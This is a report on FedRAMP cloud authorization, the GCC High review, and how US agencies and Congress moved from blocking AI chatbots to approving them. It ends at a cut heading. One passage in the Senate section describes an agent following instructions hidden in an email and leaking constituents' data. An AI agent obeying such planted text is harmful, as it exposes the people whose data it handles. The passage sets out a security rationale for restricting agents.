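Five years after FedRAMP became mandatory, many agencies were still using cloud services it had not authorized. In a survey for GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019), 15 of 24 agencies said they used such services. One agency used 90 of them, and the other 14 used a total of 157. Of the 47 cloud companies that answered a separate survey, 31 said agencies had used their unauthorized services in fiscal 2017.

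Some officials said that no authorized service met their needs. Another said that companies would not pay for FedRAMP authorization until enough agencies wanted the product. That demand is hard to build if agencies cannot use the product until the company has paid. Some services without FedRAMP authorization had still been reviewed. One agency, for example, had issued its own authority to operate while the company was waiting for FedRAMP.

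The later figures look better but are less reliable. For the first quarter of fiscal 2023, nine agencies told OMB that they were using unauthorized cloud services, and 14 said they were not. One of the nine was GSA, which runs FedRAMP. Veterans Affairs and the Treasury were not among the nine, yet both told GAO that they had used unauthorized services. The two sets of answers may have covered different periods. But OMB had not made sure that the agencies' reports were complete, even though GAO had urged it in 2019 to monitor compliance.

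An agency that ignored the requirement therefore faced little risk of being caught, and one that obeyed it could wait years for a product.

### Did authorization improve security?

Before FedRAMP, agencies sometimes read the same federal requirements differently. FedRAMP's baselines gave companies one set to meet, including strong encryption and, at the Moderate and High levels, more than a password to log in. Outside testing can also find flaws, as it had under the Common Criteria. In GAO's 2019 survey, 22 of 23 agencies said that FedRAMP's outside assessments were useful.

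Eleven agencies told GAO that FedRAMP had made their data more secure, ten said security had stayed the same, and one said it had got worse because the agency had less control over its data and less insight into how the cloud company protected it. These are the opinions of officials responsible for securing that data, and GAO did not compare breach rates.

GAO also examined ten agency systems that ran on authorized cloud services. For nine, the agency's security plan did not fully describe the required controls. For five, the agency could not fully document that the responsible official had reviewed and approved the current plan. These gaps matter because a cloud company secures only its own part of a system, and the agency must manage the rest, such as deciding who gets access. In a separate review, GAO made 35 recommendations to four departments about their cloud security practices.

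Authorized services have also suffered serious breaches. In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into GCC, a FedRAMP-authorized service that is the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, and stole emails from the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others. The breach does not show how often such services would fail without FedRAMP, and hackers have good reason to attack services that hold senior officials' email, whether or not they are authorized.

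Records of the reviews would be better evidence, because they could show whether reviewers found serious problems and what happened when they did. FedRAMP keeps most of its files closed to the public, but the details of one case are known.

### The approval of GCC High

GCC High is a set of Microsoft cloud services, including email and Teams, for sensitive government data. ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reconstructed how GCC High went through FedRAMP. It drew on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors, several of them anonymous.

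The Justice Department sponsored the product, authorized it in early 2020 and soon deployed it. FedRAMP began its own review that April and asked for diagrams of how data moved through each service and where it was encrypted. Microsoft said this was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with email alone. After some months, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted along the way. The reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail.

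A former reviewer said the two outside assessors Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, also had trouble and privately told FedRAMP that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such concerns in confidence because it knew they might not want to criticize the company paying them. It later put Kratos on a corrective plan. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and said Microsoft had supplied all the diagrams that FedRAMP's rules required.

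In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's interim director ended the process and told Microsoft it would have to start again. Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department sided with the company at a meeting that December. The department had been running GCC High for more than three years, so it had a stake in the outcome.

A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which managed to examine only two of the product's many services. The team found basic problems with scanning for weaknesses and fixing them on time, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway on December 26, 2024. The team explained in its summary that refusing authorization would affect agencies already using the product. FedRAMP attached conditions and warned agencies of unknown risks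 in a cover report.

Microsoft told ProPublica it had provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout and fixed problems where possible. John Bergin, its representative in the talks, conceded that something was always missing from the diagrams but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for drawing them. He argued that judging the product was the accredited assessors' job. Microsoft said it had never received the team's negative findings and had since met the conditions of the authorization. GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said FedRAMP had undergone "significant reforms" since 2020 and that having vendors pay their assessors creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors.

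The documents show that FedRAMP could not finish its review of GCC High and approved it largely because agencies already depended on it. The missing diagrams do not prove that the encryption was weak, and ProPublica did not report a breach. The rules had let agencies use GCC High during the review, and each new customer made it harder for FedRAMP to refuse approval. A company that supplied information slowly could therefore end up in a stronger position than when it applied. GCC High had also spread beyond the agencies. The Pentagon required its contractors' cloud products to meet FedRAMP standards, and Microsoft sold GCC High to companies such as Boeing as meeting those standards before FedRAMP had approved it.

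The review also missed that Microsoft was using engineers in China to service GCC High, even though the sponsor, the Justice Department, barred non-citizens from helping to maintain its systems without a waiver. A Justice official said the department learned this from ProPublica. Microsoft acknowledged that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told officials before 2020. It has since stopped using China-based engineers on government systems. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had disclosed a similar arrangement for GCC, the cheaper product, in its FedRAMP documents, but some former officials were surprised to learn of it.

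### Who decides whether a service is safe?

Officials have disagreed about whether FedRAMP should judge the security of cloud services itself. A 2024 White House memo said the program must be capable of rigorous reviews and should check companies' encryption. GSA has since told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide for themselves. That fits the law, under which each agency accepts its own risk. It also fits the program's resources, which ProPublica put at about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, the lowest in a decade.

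But agencies adopted FedRAMP to avoid repeating the work, and many lack the staff to examine a complex cloud service. If they treat a listing as proof of security, while FedRAMP treats it as proof of adequate paperwork, the judgment rests mainly on the vendor's account and on an assessor the vendor hired. Prosecution is the main deterrent against a false account. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies and assessors about the security of the company's cloud platform. She has pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors have not charged Accenture.

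The traditional route is closing. FedRAMP's *Important Dates for the Consolidated Rules for 2026* sets June 11, 2027, as the last day for new applications, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects in *Time for a Change* that existing traditional authorizations will end by the end of 2028. Since August 2026, some companies that lost their sponsors have been able to apply without one, and 20x does not require a sponsor at all. This removes the bottleneck that held up small companies for years. However, a service can now join the list before any agency has examined it and accepted the risk, so the first agency to buy it may also be the first to judge whether it is safe enough to use.

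## How did agencies move from blocking chatbots to approving them?

When ChatGPT became popular in early 2023, it had no FedRAMP authorization, but any civil servant with a browser could open it. A traditional review could take years, so many agencies blocked the site or told staff not to use it. By the end of 2025, the defense secretary was telling the entire military workforce to use chatbots every day. Agencies moved from blocking chatbots to approving them mostly by giving staff separate versions under government control, and some kept the public websites blocked.

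### The blocks of 2023

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) acted early, barring staff from generative AI tools in May 2023 while it studied the legal, privacy and security questions. In a memo quoted by Federal News Network, the agency warned of "identity theft, financial fraud or inadvertent release of privileged information". GSA issued an interim rule the following month. It feared that chatbots might leak government information to unauthorized platforms, Cooper (2023) reported for the trade site GovConWire.

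By early 2024 most of the large civilian agencies had written guidance, adopted a policy or temporarily blocked the technology, according to FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?*, which drew on public records requests and questions to officials. Their rules varied widely:

| Agency | What it did | What it still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | Barred the tools in May 2023 | Exceptions for "compelling" uses |
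| GSA | Blocked outside tools on government devices in June 2023 | Research and non-sensitive work with public data |
| Agriculture | Rated ChatGPT's risk "high" in March 2023 and barred official use in October | Uses approved by a review board |
| Energy | Temporarily blocked ChatGPT | Exceptions for business needs, and a secure test environment |
| Veterans Affairs | Kept ChatGPT and similar services off its network | Low-risk pilots |
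| Homeland Security | Conditionally approved ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and DALL-E 2 in late 2023 | Use with public information, after training |

The Space Force paused use of the tools that September. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that a memo barred members from putting any government data into web-based generative AI. The Space Force cited "data aggregation risks", according to iTnews Asia's *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*. The phrase usually refers to the danger that individually harmless pieces of information reveal something sensitive when combined.

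Some Guardians were already using AI at work. The founder of Ask Sage, a commercial AI platform, said about 500 of them had used it over the previous six months with no reported security incidents, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban*. The Pentagon could not verify how many people across the military used Ask Sage. It said it was concerned about protecting sensitive data and about whether staff could trace and trust a chatbot's answers.

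As with Kaspersky and Huawei, officials were mostly acting on what could happen. They also disagreed about ChatGPT, which the Department of Agriculture rated high risk in the same year that Homeland Security conditionally approved it. OpenAI disputed the relevance of a software vulnerability that Agriculture cited. The two departments were also judging different uses. Homeland Security required staff to enter only public information, and a leak of that would do little harm.

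Most of these measures were internal rules on use, some backed by a block on the agency's network, so officials could lift them without waiting for Congress to repeal a law.

### Pauses in Maine and the Netherlands

Maine went further than most US agencies. On June 21, 2023, the state's technology office, MaineIT, banned generative AI for all executive branch business, and on any device connected to the state network, for at least six months. Its *Cybersecurity Directive 2023-03* (2023) cited privacy, bias, misinformation and malware, and said the complete risk "remains unknown". Agencies could request waivers and keep using chatbots that MaineIT had already approved.

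Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubted that waiting would help. "I would question how much is going to be different in six months," he said in StateScoop's *Maine taps brakes on ChatGPT use*. The pause lasted nine months, and the state then adopted principles and an acceptable use policy. The Maine Office of Information Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* now sets these out. It bars staff from putting confidential information into tools the state has not approved and requires a person to review AI output. Pugh's doubt had some basis, since some federal agencies had written similar data rules in 2023 without a government-wide pause, but Maine did use the time to assess the risks and write its policy.

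The Dutch government's reasons were more legal. In mid-2023 it surveyed eight national organizations, including the tax authority and the defense ministry, and found that many civil servants were already experimenting with tools such as ChatGPT. That December, Alexandra van Huffelen, the state secretary for digitalization, sent parliament a provisional position in the *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Dutch Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, 2023).

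Van Huffelen distinguished between tools with and without a government contract, because only a contract lets the state negotiate how the vendor handles data and what it must disclose about training. She wrote that uncontracted tools generally could not show that they complied with privacy and copyright law, partly because developers had trained them on material copied from the web. In principle, national government organizations therefore could not use these tools where doing so risked breaking the law, unless both vendor and user could demonstrate compliance. Before using any generative AI, an organization had to assess the risks of each use and consult its chief information officer and data protection officer.

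The letter said this was not a categorical ban ("geen categorisch verbod"). Sanchez-Graells, in *GenAI in the public sector*, treats it as a default prohibition. That is closer to how it would work for an employee, who could not use ChatGPT until somebody had shown that using it was lawful.

In April 2025, the Dutch government relaxed its position and gave civil servants more freedom to use generative AI for work such as permit applications and answering inquiries, according to Digital Government's *Government expands position on use of generative AI* (2025). They still had to meet conditions, including clear risk analyses. One of the government's examples was an assistant that the Province of South Holland built for its officials as a secure alternative to ChatGPT. The text published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, also recommends applications developed and managed in Europe, to avoid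 unwanted dependence on countries outside the EU.

### From discouraging bans to requiring a plan

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), discouraged US agencies from "broad general bans or blocks" on generative AI. It said they should instead limit access to particular services after specific risk assessments, and give staff secure tools at least for experiments and low-risk routine work. The order also told GSA to write a plan for prioritizing chatbots, coding tools and image generators for FedRAMP authorization.

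The order discouraged blocks but did not prohibit them, and several remained. Months later, FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT* reported that the Energy Department and Veterans Affairs had confirmed their blocks. An Energy spokesperson said the block had given the department a chance to remind staff of its existing policies. The department was meanwhile testing AI tools and had agreements with Microsoft and Google, so it was limiting the public product while preparing a replacement.

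President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In April, the White House budget office (OMB) replaced the Biden-era guidance with two memoranda. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in adoption, according to the White House (2025).

The first memorandum, M-25-21, covers how agencies use AI. OMB's director, Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told agencies to remove barriers to adoption and set several deadlines:

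- Each agency had 60 days to name or keep a chief AI officer, who promotes AI as well as overseeing its risks.
- The largest agencies had 180 days to write a public strategy for removing barriers to responsible use.
- Agencies were to have a generative AI policy within 270 days, or by the end of December 2025, with terms of acceptable use and safeguards.
- By April 3, 2026, agencies had to document minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI or stop using it.

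Most agencies must also publish an inventory of their AI uses every year.

AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A chatbot that shortens a meeting memo would not normally qualify. It would qualify if an official relied mainly on its summary of a medical file to refuse a benefit, even though a person made the final decision. The agency would then have to test the system, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide for human intervention. A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them.

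None of this replaces the authority to operate. Vought kept the decision to accept the risk of an AI use separate from the decision to authorize the system, so an agency may need to make both decisions.

The second memorandum, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), covers purchases. It requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data, including what the AI produces, unless the agency explicitly agrees. Vendors may keep data only when the contract reasonably requires it. Agencies must also avoid depending on a single vendor and buy American AI where they can, much as the Dutch favor European tools. These rules apply to new solicitations and contract renewals from about October 2025.

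The purchasing rules exempt common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor that suggests text. But if an agency bought the word processor mainly for its AI, the rules would probably apply. As vendors build chatbots into office software, it will be harder to tell which products are exempt. Neither memorandum covers AI in national security systems.

Much of the earlier policy survived the change in tone. Brookings found that OMB merged two Biden-era categories, AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety, into the single high-impact category, and kept testing, monitoring and waivers. The Federation of American Scientists describes the new model as more flexible and driven by the agencies. The federation had earlier found that AI guidance layered on ordinary purchasing rules left agencies and vendors unsure when to assess risk.

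### Chatbots that agencies ran themselves

Agencies had little to offer staff in place of public chatbots until they had their own tools. In June 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, a chatbot that combined commercial tools and ran on NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network, so users did not have to send government text to a public website. According to the laboratory, users signed in with a military ID card, and neither they nor their units paid extra.

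About 80,000 people used NIPRGPT in its first three months and more than 700,000 before it closed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. Some may have tried it only once, but the totals still show that demand went far beyond a small group of enthusiasts.

The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) confirmed that NIPRGPT had an authority to operate. The Air Force had accepted the risk, but that did not oblige the Army to do the same. In April 2025 the Army blocked NIPRGPT on its networks, citing cybersecurity and data concerns. The Army had its own chatbot, CamoGPT, and an Army official told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the service was moving from experiments to proper controls.

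The Department of Homeland Security opened its own chatbot, DHSChat, to about 19,000 headquarters staff in December 2024, with pilot users in ten of its agencies (Boyce, 2024, *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*). The State Department also introduced an internal chatbot, StateChat.

Homeland Security became stricter about public chatbots once it had its own. It had let trained staff use ChatGPT and Claude with public information since 2023. But in June 2025 the Coast Guard, which is part of the department, told its members that a new departmental policy barred commercial chatbots at work. *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025) directed them instead to DHSChat, CamoGPT and NIPRGPT, although the Army had blocked NIPRGPT two months earlier.

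Madhu Gottumukkala, acting director of the department's cybersecurity agency, CISA, had obtained a special exception to the stricter policy that let him use ChatGPT while the department blocked it for most employees, according to IBTimes UK's *DHS investigates Head of US Cyber Defence Agency Gottumukkala*. Politico reported in January 2026 that he had uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version the previous summer. Senator Chuck Grassley's letter asking for an explanation cited reports that the department had reviewed whether the uploads exposed government information (Grassley, 2026). If the reports are accurate, the failure was in how the exception was used, since the block would have stopped the uploads.

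### Shared platforms

Running a separate chatbot in every department duplicates work, and a small agency may not be able to afford its own. In August 2025 GSA launched USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try models from several companies side by side before buying. According to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025), agencies pay nothing up front, can experiment without exposing sensitive data, and get dashboards that track how staff use the tools.

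The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform for everyday work, on December 9, 2025. It included a government edition of Google's Gemini that could handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote to the workforce that he expected every member to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately". Two months later, more than a million people had used it, according to *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026). That is roughly a third of the department's three million personnel, though some may have logged in only once to follow Hegseth's instruction.

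The launch annoyed some users. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reported that staff had received little training or technical guidance, and quoted a defense official who called the platform a set of separate commercial products "that you lock yourself into". The department now offers free live and on-demand training.

GenAI.mil also led the Air Force to close NIPRGPT on December 31, 2025, instead of during 2026 as planned. Users had three weeks to move. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported that chat histories would disappear, files would not transfer automatically, and the Air Force had provided no export tool. People who had built their work around an approved tool had to manually copy anything they wanted to keep.

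MeriTalk later reported that the Air Force and the Space Force had formally adopted GenAI.mil. The Space Force had gone from pausing chatbots to making one its standard tool in a little over two years. The Pentagon announced in February 2026 that it would add ChatGPT to the platform, but ChatGPT did not go live until about the start of September, when Grok also became available. Lopez noted in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users could now get a second and third opinion.

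### How chatbots got to the front of the FedRAMP queue

Civilian agencies that wanted a commercial chatbot still needed a version they could authorize. On August 12, 2025, the council of agency chief information officers urgently asked FedRAMP to give priority to chatbots for everyday government work. FedRAMP agreed within a week. The 2023 executive order had also included coding tools and image generators, but FedRAMP (2025) limited the new priority to "conversational AI engines" for routine and repeated use by federal workers. A service had to meet five criteria:

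1. **Enterprise features.** An agency must be able to connect the service to its own login system, create and remove accounts automatically, give users different permissions and see how staff use the service.
2. **Data separation.** The vendor must guarantee that whatever a model learns from a customer's data stays in that customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise.
3. **Demand.** At least five of the 24 largest agencies must want the service, or the council must recommend it.
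4. **Availability.** Agencies must be able to buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a set of contracts with terms negotiated in advance.
5. **Readiness.** The vendor must be able to meet the requirements for FedRAMP 20x within two months of acceptance.

These criteria determined which services FedRAMP would help first, but vendors still had to pass the security assessment. Accepted vendors got extra help before and after applying and could submit at any time. The demand test favored well-known companies, because a newcomer would struggle to interest five large agencies in a product they could not yet easily use. ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the list. It had the council's recommendation and demand from more than five agencies.

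By December 2025, agencies could also buy several of these chatbots at steep discounts, ahead of the security approvals. FedRAMP (2025) described the coming authorizations as "legitimizing the use of these heavily discounted, available services". The deals put some pressure on FedRAMP to approve the chatbots, although the products were not yet as entrenched as Microsoft's GCC High.

### How 20x gathers evidence

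On the traditional route, a company's security plan and the assessor's tests describe its systems at one point in time, and they can be out of date the next day if the systems change.

In 20x, FedRAMP asks for evidence on a shorter list of key security indicators. Each indicator describes a result a secure cloud service should achieve, such as strong login protection or reliable logging. The company decides how to demonstrate the result and uses software to collect as much evidence as possible.

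Suppose the indicator requires a second proof of identity, such as a security key, from everyone who can change the system. On the traditional route, the company might describe its login policy and the assessor might check a sample of accounts. With automation, a script can check every account with that access and list any that lack a second proof. The company can rerun the script every few days, so an agency can see whether the protection still works months after approval.

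FedRAMP developed its approval process in phases. It opened the first pilot, for Low authorizations, to any company, and its staff later described the experience as "a bit chaotic and overwhelming". For the second pilot, at the Moderate level, companies first had to explain their approach. FedRAMP also added requirements that they carry out repeated validation, find and fix weaknesses, share evidence with agencies and recommend secure settings to customers.

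Automated checks work best on facts a computer can look up, such as whether a disk is encrypted. They are less useful for judging whether a system's overall design is sound or whether the company wrote the right checks. For example, a list of correct settings might not have settled the dispute over encryption in GCC High.

### ChatGPT Enterprise from priority to approval

OpenAI expected to get ChatGPT Enterprise through the lowest level in less than three months. The process took longer, but ended at a higher level:

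| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | GSA announces FedRAMP 20x |
| August 18, 2025 | AI prioritization takes effect, with ChatGPT Enterprise first on the list |
| Early November 2025 | Planned date for its 20x Low authorization |
| December 10, 2025 | FedRAMP expects to authorize three prioritized AI services at Low in January 2026 |
| April 27, 2026 | OpenAI announces 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API |

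A federal government shutdown from October 1 to November 12 probably contributed to the delay. OpenAI (2026) did not mention a Low authorization in its April announcement, so the company may have gone straight to Moderate or not publicized the earlier step. A Moderate authorization is more useful because it lets agencies use the service for more sensitive work.

The approval of ChatGPT Enterprise took 252 days from the start of prioritization, or a little over eight months. That was about a quarter to a third of the two to three years that the traditional route could take, but it was longer than GSA had suggested. When the agency announced the priority in August 2025, its deputy administrator said that 20x cut the timeline "from months to a few weeks".

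The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of 20x. OpenAI was a priority applicant with extra help from FedRAMP, and the 252 days don't include any preparation it did before August. The traditional route had also become faster. By December 2025, FedRAMP was finishing its final review of traditional packages in under 30 days, so much of the time OpenAI saved may have come from not needing a sponsor.

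Each agency still has to authorize its own use of ChatGPT, and the version it gets can lag behind the commercial one. OpenAI offered agencies GPT-5.5, then among its most powerful models, but its coding agent, Codex, was due later. The company planned to notify customers of significant changes as it added features, so agencies must read those notices to know what they are running.

### Did speed replace scrutiny?

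FedRAMP was trying to approve more services on its lowest budget in a decade. In August 2025, GSA warned that the push for new authorizations would affect the timing of FedRAMP's other projects. A team of about two dozen people can't examine many complicated services in depth, so it is reasonable to suspect that some of the speed came from less thorough reviews.

FedRAMP argues that 20x gives agencies better evidence than long documents did. In an open letter to the program's board in December 2025, its director, Pete Waterman, wrote that vendors would have to give agencies the information they needed for the first decision and later ones. For the prioritized chatbots, FedRAMP staff would review the evidence with agency officials, and the vendor would be available to answer questions. OpenAI also said that it had not had to choose "between speed and rigor", although it is not a neutral source.

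FedRAMP also planned to assess the first three AI services itself, which it had never done before. Vendors would therefore not be paying their own assessors, but the same office would promote, test and approve the services, with no separate assessor to catch its mistakes.

Agencies may be the weaker part of the plan. Waterman acknowledged that most had not updated their security policies as the law required, and he blamed FedRAMP for not giving them a clear starting point. He had spent the previous nine months mainly winning back industry's trust, and said FedRAMP now needed to do the same with agencies. Better evidence improves security only if agencies have people who can read it and are willing to refuse a product. No one has yet published a comparison of security failures in 20x and traditional services, so the effect on security is unknown.

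FedRAMP had planned "wide-scale adoption" of 20x, its automated route, for April to September 2026. But by late November, only about 7 percent of its listed services had come through 20x. That share should grow once the traditional route closes to new applicants in 2027.

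## How have legislatures restricted generative AI?

Much like the agencies, legislatures first allowed experiments with chatbots and later approved them for everyday work. They did so under their own rules, without waiting for FedRAMP. The Senate approved ChatGPT Enterprise for use with Senate data in March 2026, a month before FedRAMP authorized it for agencies.

### The House starts with one chatbot

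In April 2023 the House's digital staff obtained 40 licenses for ChatGPT Plus, the paid consumer version, so offices could experiment with it. That June the Chief Administrative Officer, Catherine Szpindor, issued the chamber's first rules on chatbots. Staff could use ChatGPT Plus for research and evaluation, but could not make it part of their regular work. They had to turn on its privacy settings and could paste in only text that was already public. The rules banned the free version, as Axios' *Scoop* later noted, and every other chatbot.

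The House next restricted Microsoft Copilot, which could run as a separate chatbot or, in paid versions, inside Word, Excel and Outlook. On March 29, 2024, Szpindor told staff that Copilot was "unauthorized for House use" and that the House would remove it from all its Windows devices and block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024) and Axios. The House's cybersecurity office had found a risk of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services".

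The House objected to where Copilot sent data rather than to its underlying technology, which came from OpenAI, since it still allowed OpenAI's own chatbot, ChatGPT Plus. ChatGPT Plus also sent text to outside servers, so that alone does not fully explain why the House treated the two tools differently. One likely reason is that staff had to open ChatGPT and paste something in, while Copilot could appear inside the programs where they kept their work.

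Szpindor's office said the block applied to the commercial version and promised to evaluate the government edition that Microsoft was planning, which showed Microsoft what kind of product the House might accept. Microsoft acknowledged that government users had stricter security needs.

### The House policy of 2024

The House replaced its rule on a single product with a broader AI policy in 2024. About 150 chiefs of staff attended a private, bipartisan meeting that year with House officers and outside experts to discuss how much AI should be used in legislative work. The Committee on House Administration (2024) approved the policy between July and September. The policy set principles for responsible use and defined which uses were allowed.

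In September, officials also cleared ChatGPT Pro for congressional devices and were still considering Copilot, according to NOTUS, a Washington news site. The committee hoped to run larger trials and eventually offer tools to the whole chamber.

The House bought 6,000 Copilot licenses in the summer of 2025, and offices could sign up from January 2026. Officials thought Copilot would be more secure because the House already ran on Microsoft software and could keep its work inside one system. The Washington Post reported that by August 2026 about half the licenses were in use and the House had extended the deal.

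By April 2026 the House had conditionally approved Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT Pro and Claude Pro, according to a POPVOX Foundation review cited in Roll Call's *Congress has been slow on AI. This staffer tried his own thing* (2026). By August, officials were reviewing more tools.

### What House staff may do with them

Current House guidance protects constituents' information and forbids staff to generate deepfakes or make personnel decisions with AI. It also forbids them to let a chatbot finalize legislation, so a person must settle the text of any bill a chatbot drafts.

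Copilot is also built to refuse political requests, such as writing a post that criticizes a party or a politician. Much of what a congressional press office writes is political, so staff have a reason to use one of the other chatbots instead.

The guidance does not prevent careless use. In the summer of 2026, the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna filed an amendment to the annual defense bill with a summary that began with gibberish and included a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". An aide had pasted in the chatbot's answer without editing it. The Washington Post found that this broke no House rule. Luna was unconcerned and said most staff use AI.

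Members can set much stricter rules for their own offices. Some have banned AI completely, according to an interview published by AEI. Senator Slotkin's staff may use it to work faster but not to produce "final products" such as floor speeches. A Republican press secretary whose office tightly limits AI complained that other offices had an unfair advantage, because her team could write many more op-eds with it. She had also caught her press assistant breaking the office's policy.

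### The Senate moves from research to official work

The Senate at first allowed its staff to use three chatbots (ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing chat) for research and evaluation with non-sensitive data. Senate staff had more choice than House staff did in 2023, though for similarly limited purposes.

In October 2025 the Senate adopted an AI policy and set up a board to oversee the technology, according to the Senate's Sergeant at Arms in *Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway* (Hemingway, 2026). With the board's support, her chief information officer approved three products for use with Senate data in March 2026: Microsoft Copilot Chat, ChatGPT Enterprise and Google Workspace with Gemini Chat.

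Copilot Chat was immediately available to every employee for free. Each employee could also have a free license for either Gemini or ChatGPT, but not both, according to 404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*. The memo listed drafting, summarizing, research and talking points among the routine work Copilot could help with. It remained unclear how staff who handle sensitive or classified material should use the tools.

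The three approved products came from the companies whose chatbots the Senate had first allowed for research. Claude was not among the three, and the memo gave no reason. Hemingway's staff were reviewing more than 40 other tools in April, and she asked Congress for $2.8 million to keep paying for licenses in fiscal 2027.

The civic technology company POPVOX searched samples of Senate spending data through March 2026 to learn which AI tools Senate offices use. It found no payments that named OpenAI, Anthropic or several other AI vendors, but cautioned that the Senate could still be using their tools because the data may not show those purchases.

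### Why Senate staff cannot use agents

None of these approvals covered agentic tools. In September 2026, Senate offices were still not authorized to use the advanced tools at the center of the debate about AI safety, McDaniel reported for NPR.

The Senate's AI policy is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it bans all AI platforms from accessing Senate resources on their own. *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026) described such a ban, under which AI platforms "cannot independently access" internal drives, shared folders, email, Teams chats or other Senate resources. The March memo has very similar wording, but only in its assurance about Copilot Chat.

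Staff need approval before using a tool with Senate data, and no agent has it, so they can't use agents with that data whether or not there is a ban. But approving a tool is easier than lifting a ban. Hemingway told senators in April that her office planned to review agents in fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Her example was an agent that books plane tickets.

The limit excludes programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which can read and edit the files on a computer and run commands there. An aide could ask Claude Code to write a program that combines a folder of spreadsheets and to fix any errors that come up. With Copilot Chat, the aide would have to choose what to share and then act on the answer. The Senate has also not approved Claude for use with its data, even as a chatbot.

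Chatbots are hard to keep separate from agents because vendors keep adding features to existing products. Business versions of ChatGPT and Gemini can connect to email and stored files if an administrator allows it. The Senate therefore has to control the settings of its approved tools as well as which tools it approves. Hemingway's office also plans to evaluate AI features added to software the Senate already supports.

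The House has been more willing to connect AI to its own data. It plans a platform for Outlook and OneDrive, though Keeping Pace found no formal approval of agents in the House either. An assistant that searches a mailbox can expose far more than one that sees only what a user pastes in, even if it cannot send messages or delete files.

### Should lawmakers be able to try what they regulate?

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, complained to NPR that lawmakers often write rules for technology they have never used. His group has an interest in lighter regulation, but people who want stricter rules have made the same point. Senator Bernie Sanders, a prominent critic of unregulated AI, told NOTUS that "you can't understand what you're talking about" without getting a sense of the technology.

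On the day NPR published its report, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to halt advanced AI development until a new federal department could set safety rules. A senator weighing that bill might watch an agent work for an hour and learn how it handles an obstacle and how easily a user stops checking what it does, which is harder to learn from a chatbot that summarizes a memo.

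Congress also has to oversee an executive branch that is adopting AI quickly. A person familiar with House operations told The Washington Post that if Congress does not keep pace, "we're not performing effective oversight". Lobbyists and advocacy groups already use AI agents to contact Congress and track legislation, so staff receive the output of tools they may not use themselves.

The security argument for restricting agents concerns the data they could access. A Senate office holds constituents' medical and financial details, draft bills and private correspondence with other offices. An agent that misread an instruction, or followed one that an outsider had hidden in an email, could send that material to the wrong person before anyone noticed.

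Lawmakers can try an AI agent without giving it access to the Senate's email. The Senate could set up a few separate computers that hold only public documents. Hemingway's office already runs an AI working group with more than 300 members from 78 Senate offices, and the group could host sessions for trying the agent.

Some people have found their own ways to learn. Sanders recorded a conversation with Claude on a phone in his office, although Claude is not on the Senate's list for official data. In the House, Zachary Florman, a communications director who says he cannot code, used his own Gemini subscription to build a bot that monitors the websites of the House clerk and the majority leader. It alerts users to new bills and summarizes them, with page numbers so users can check the summaries. Florman built it in his free time with public information, so it put no House data at risk. But if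 Congress relies on such projects, only staff with spare time and money will get the experience.

The complaint can also be overstated. A chatbot and an agent may run on the same model, so Senate staff may still have access to the most capable models, though they lack experience of those models acting on their own. Lawmakers also regulate aircraft and medicines without using them at work, and rely on hearings and expert staff to understand the risks.

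### The European Parliament and built-in AI

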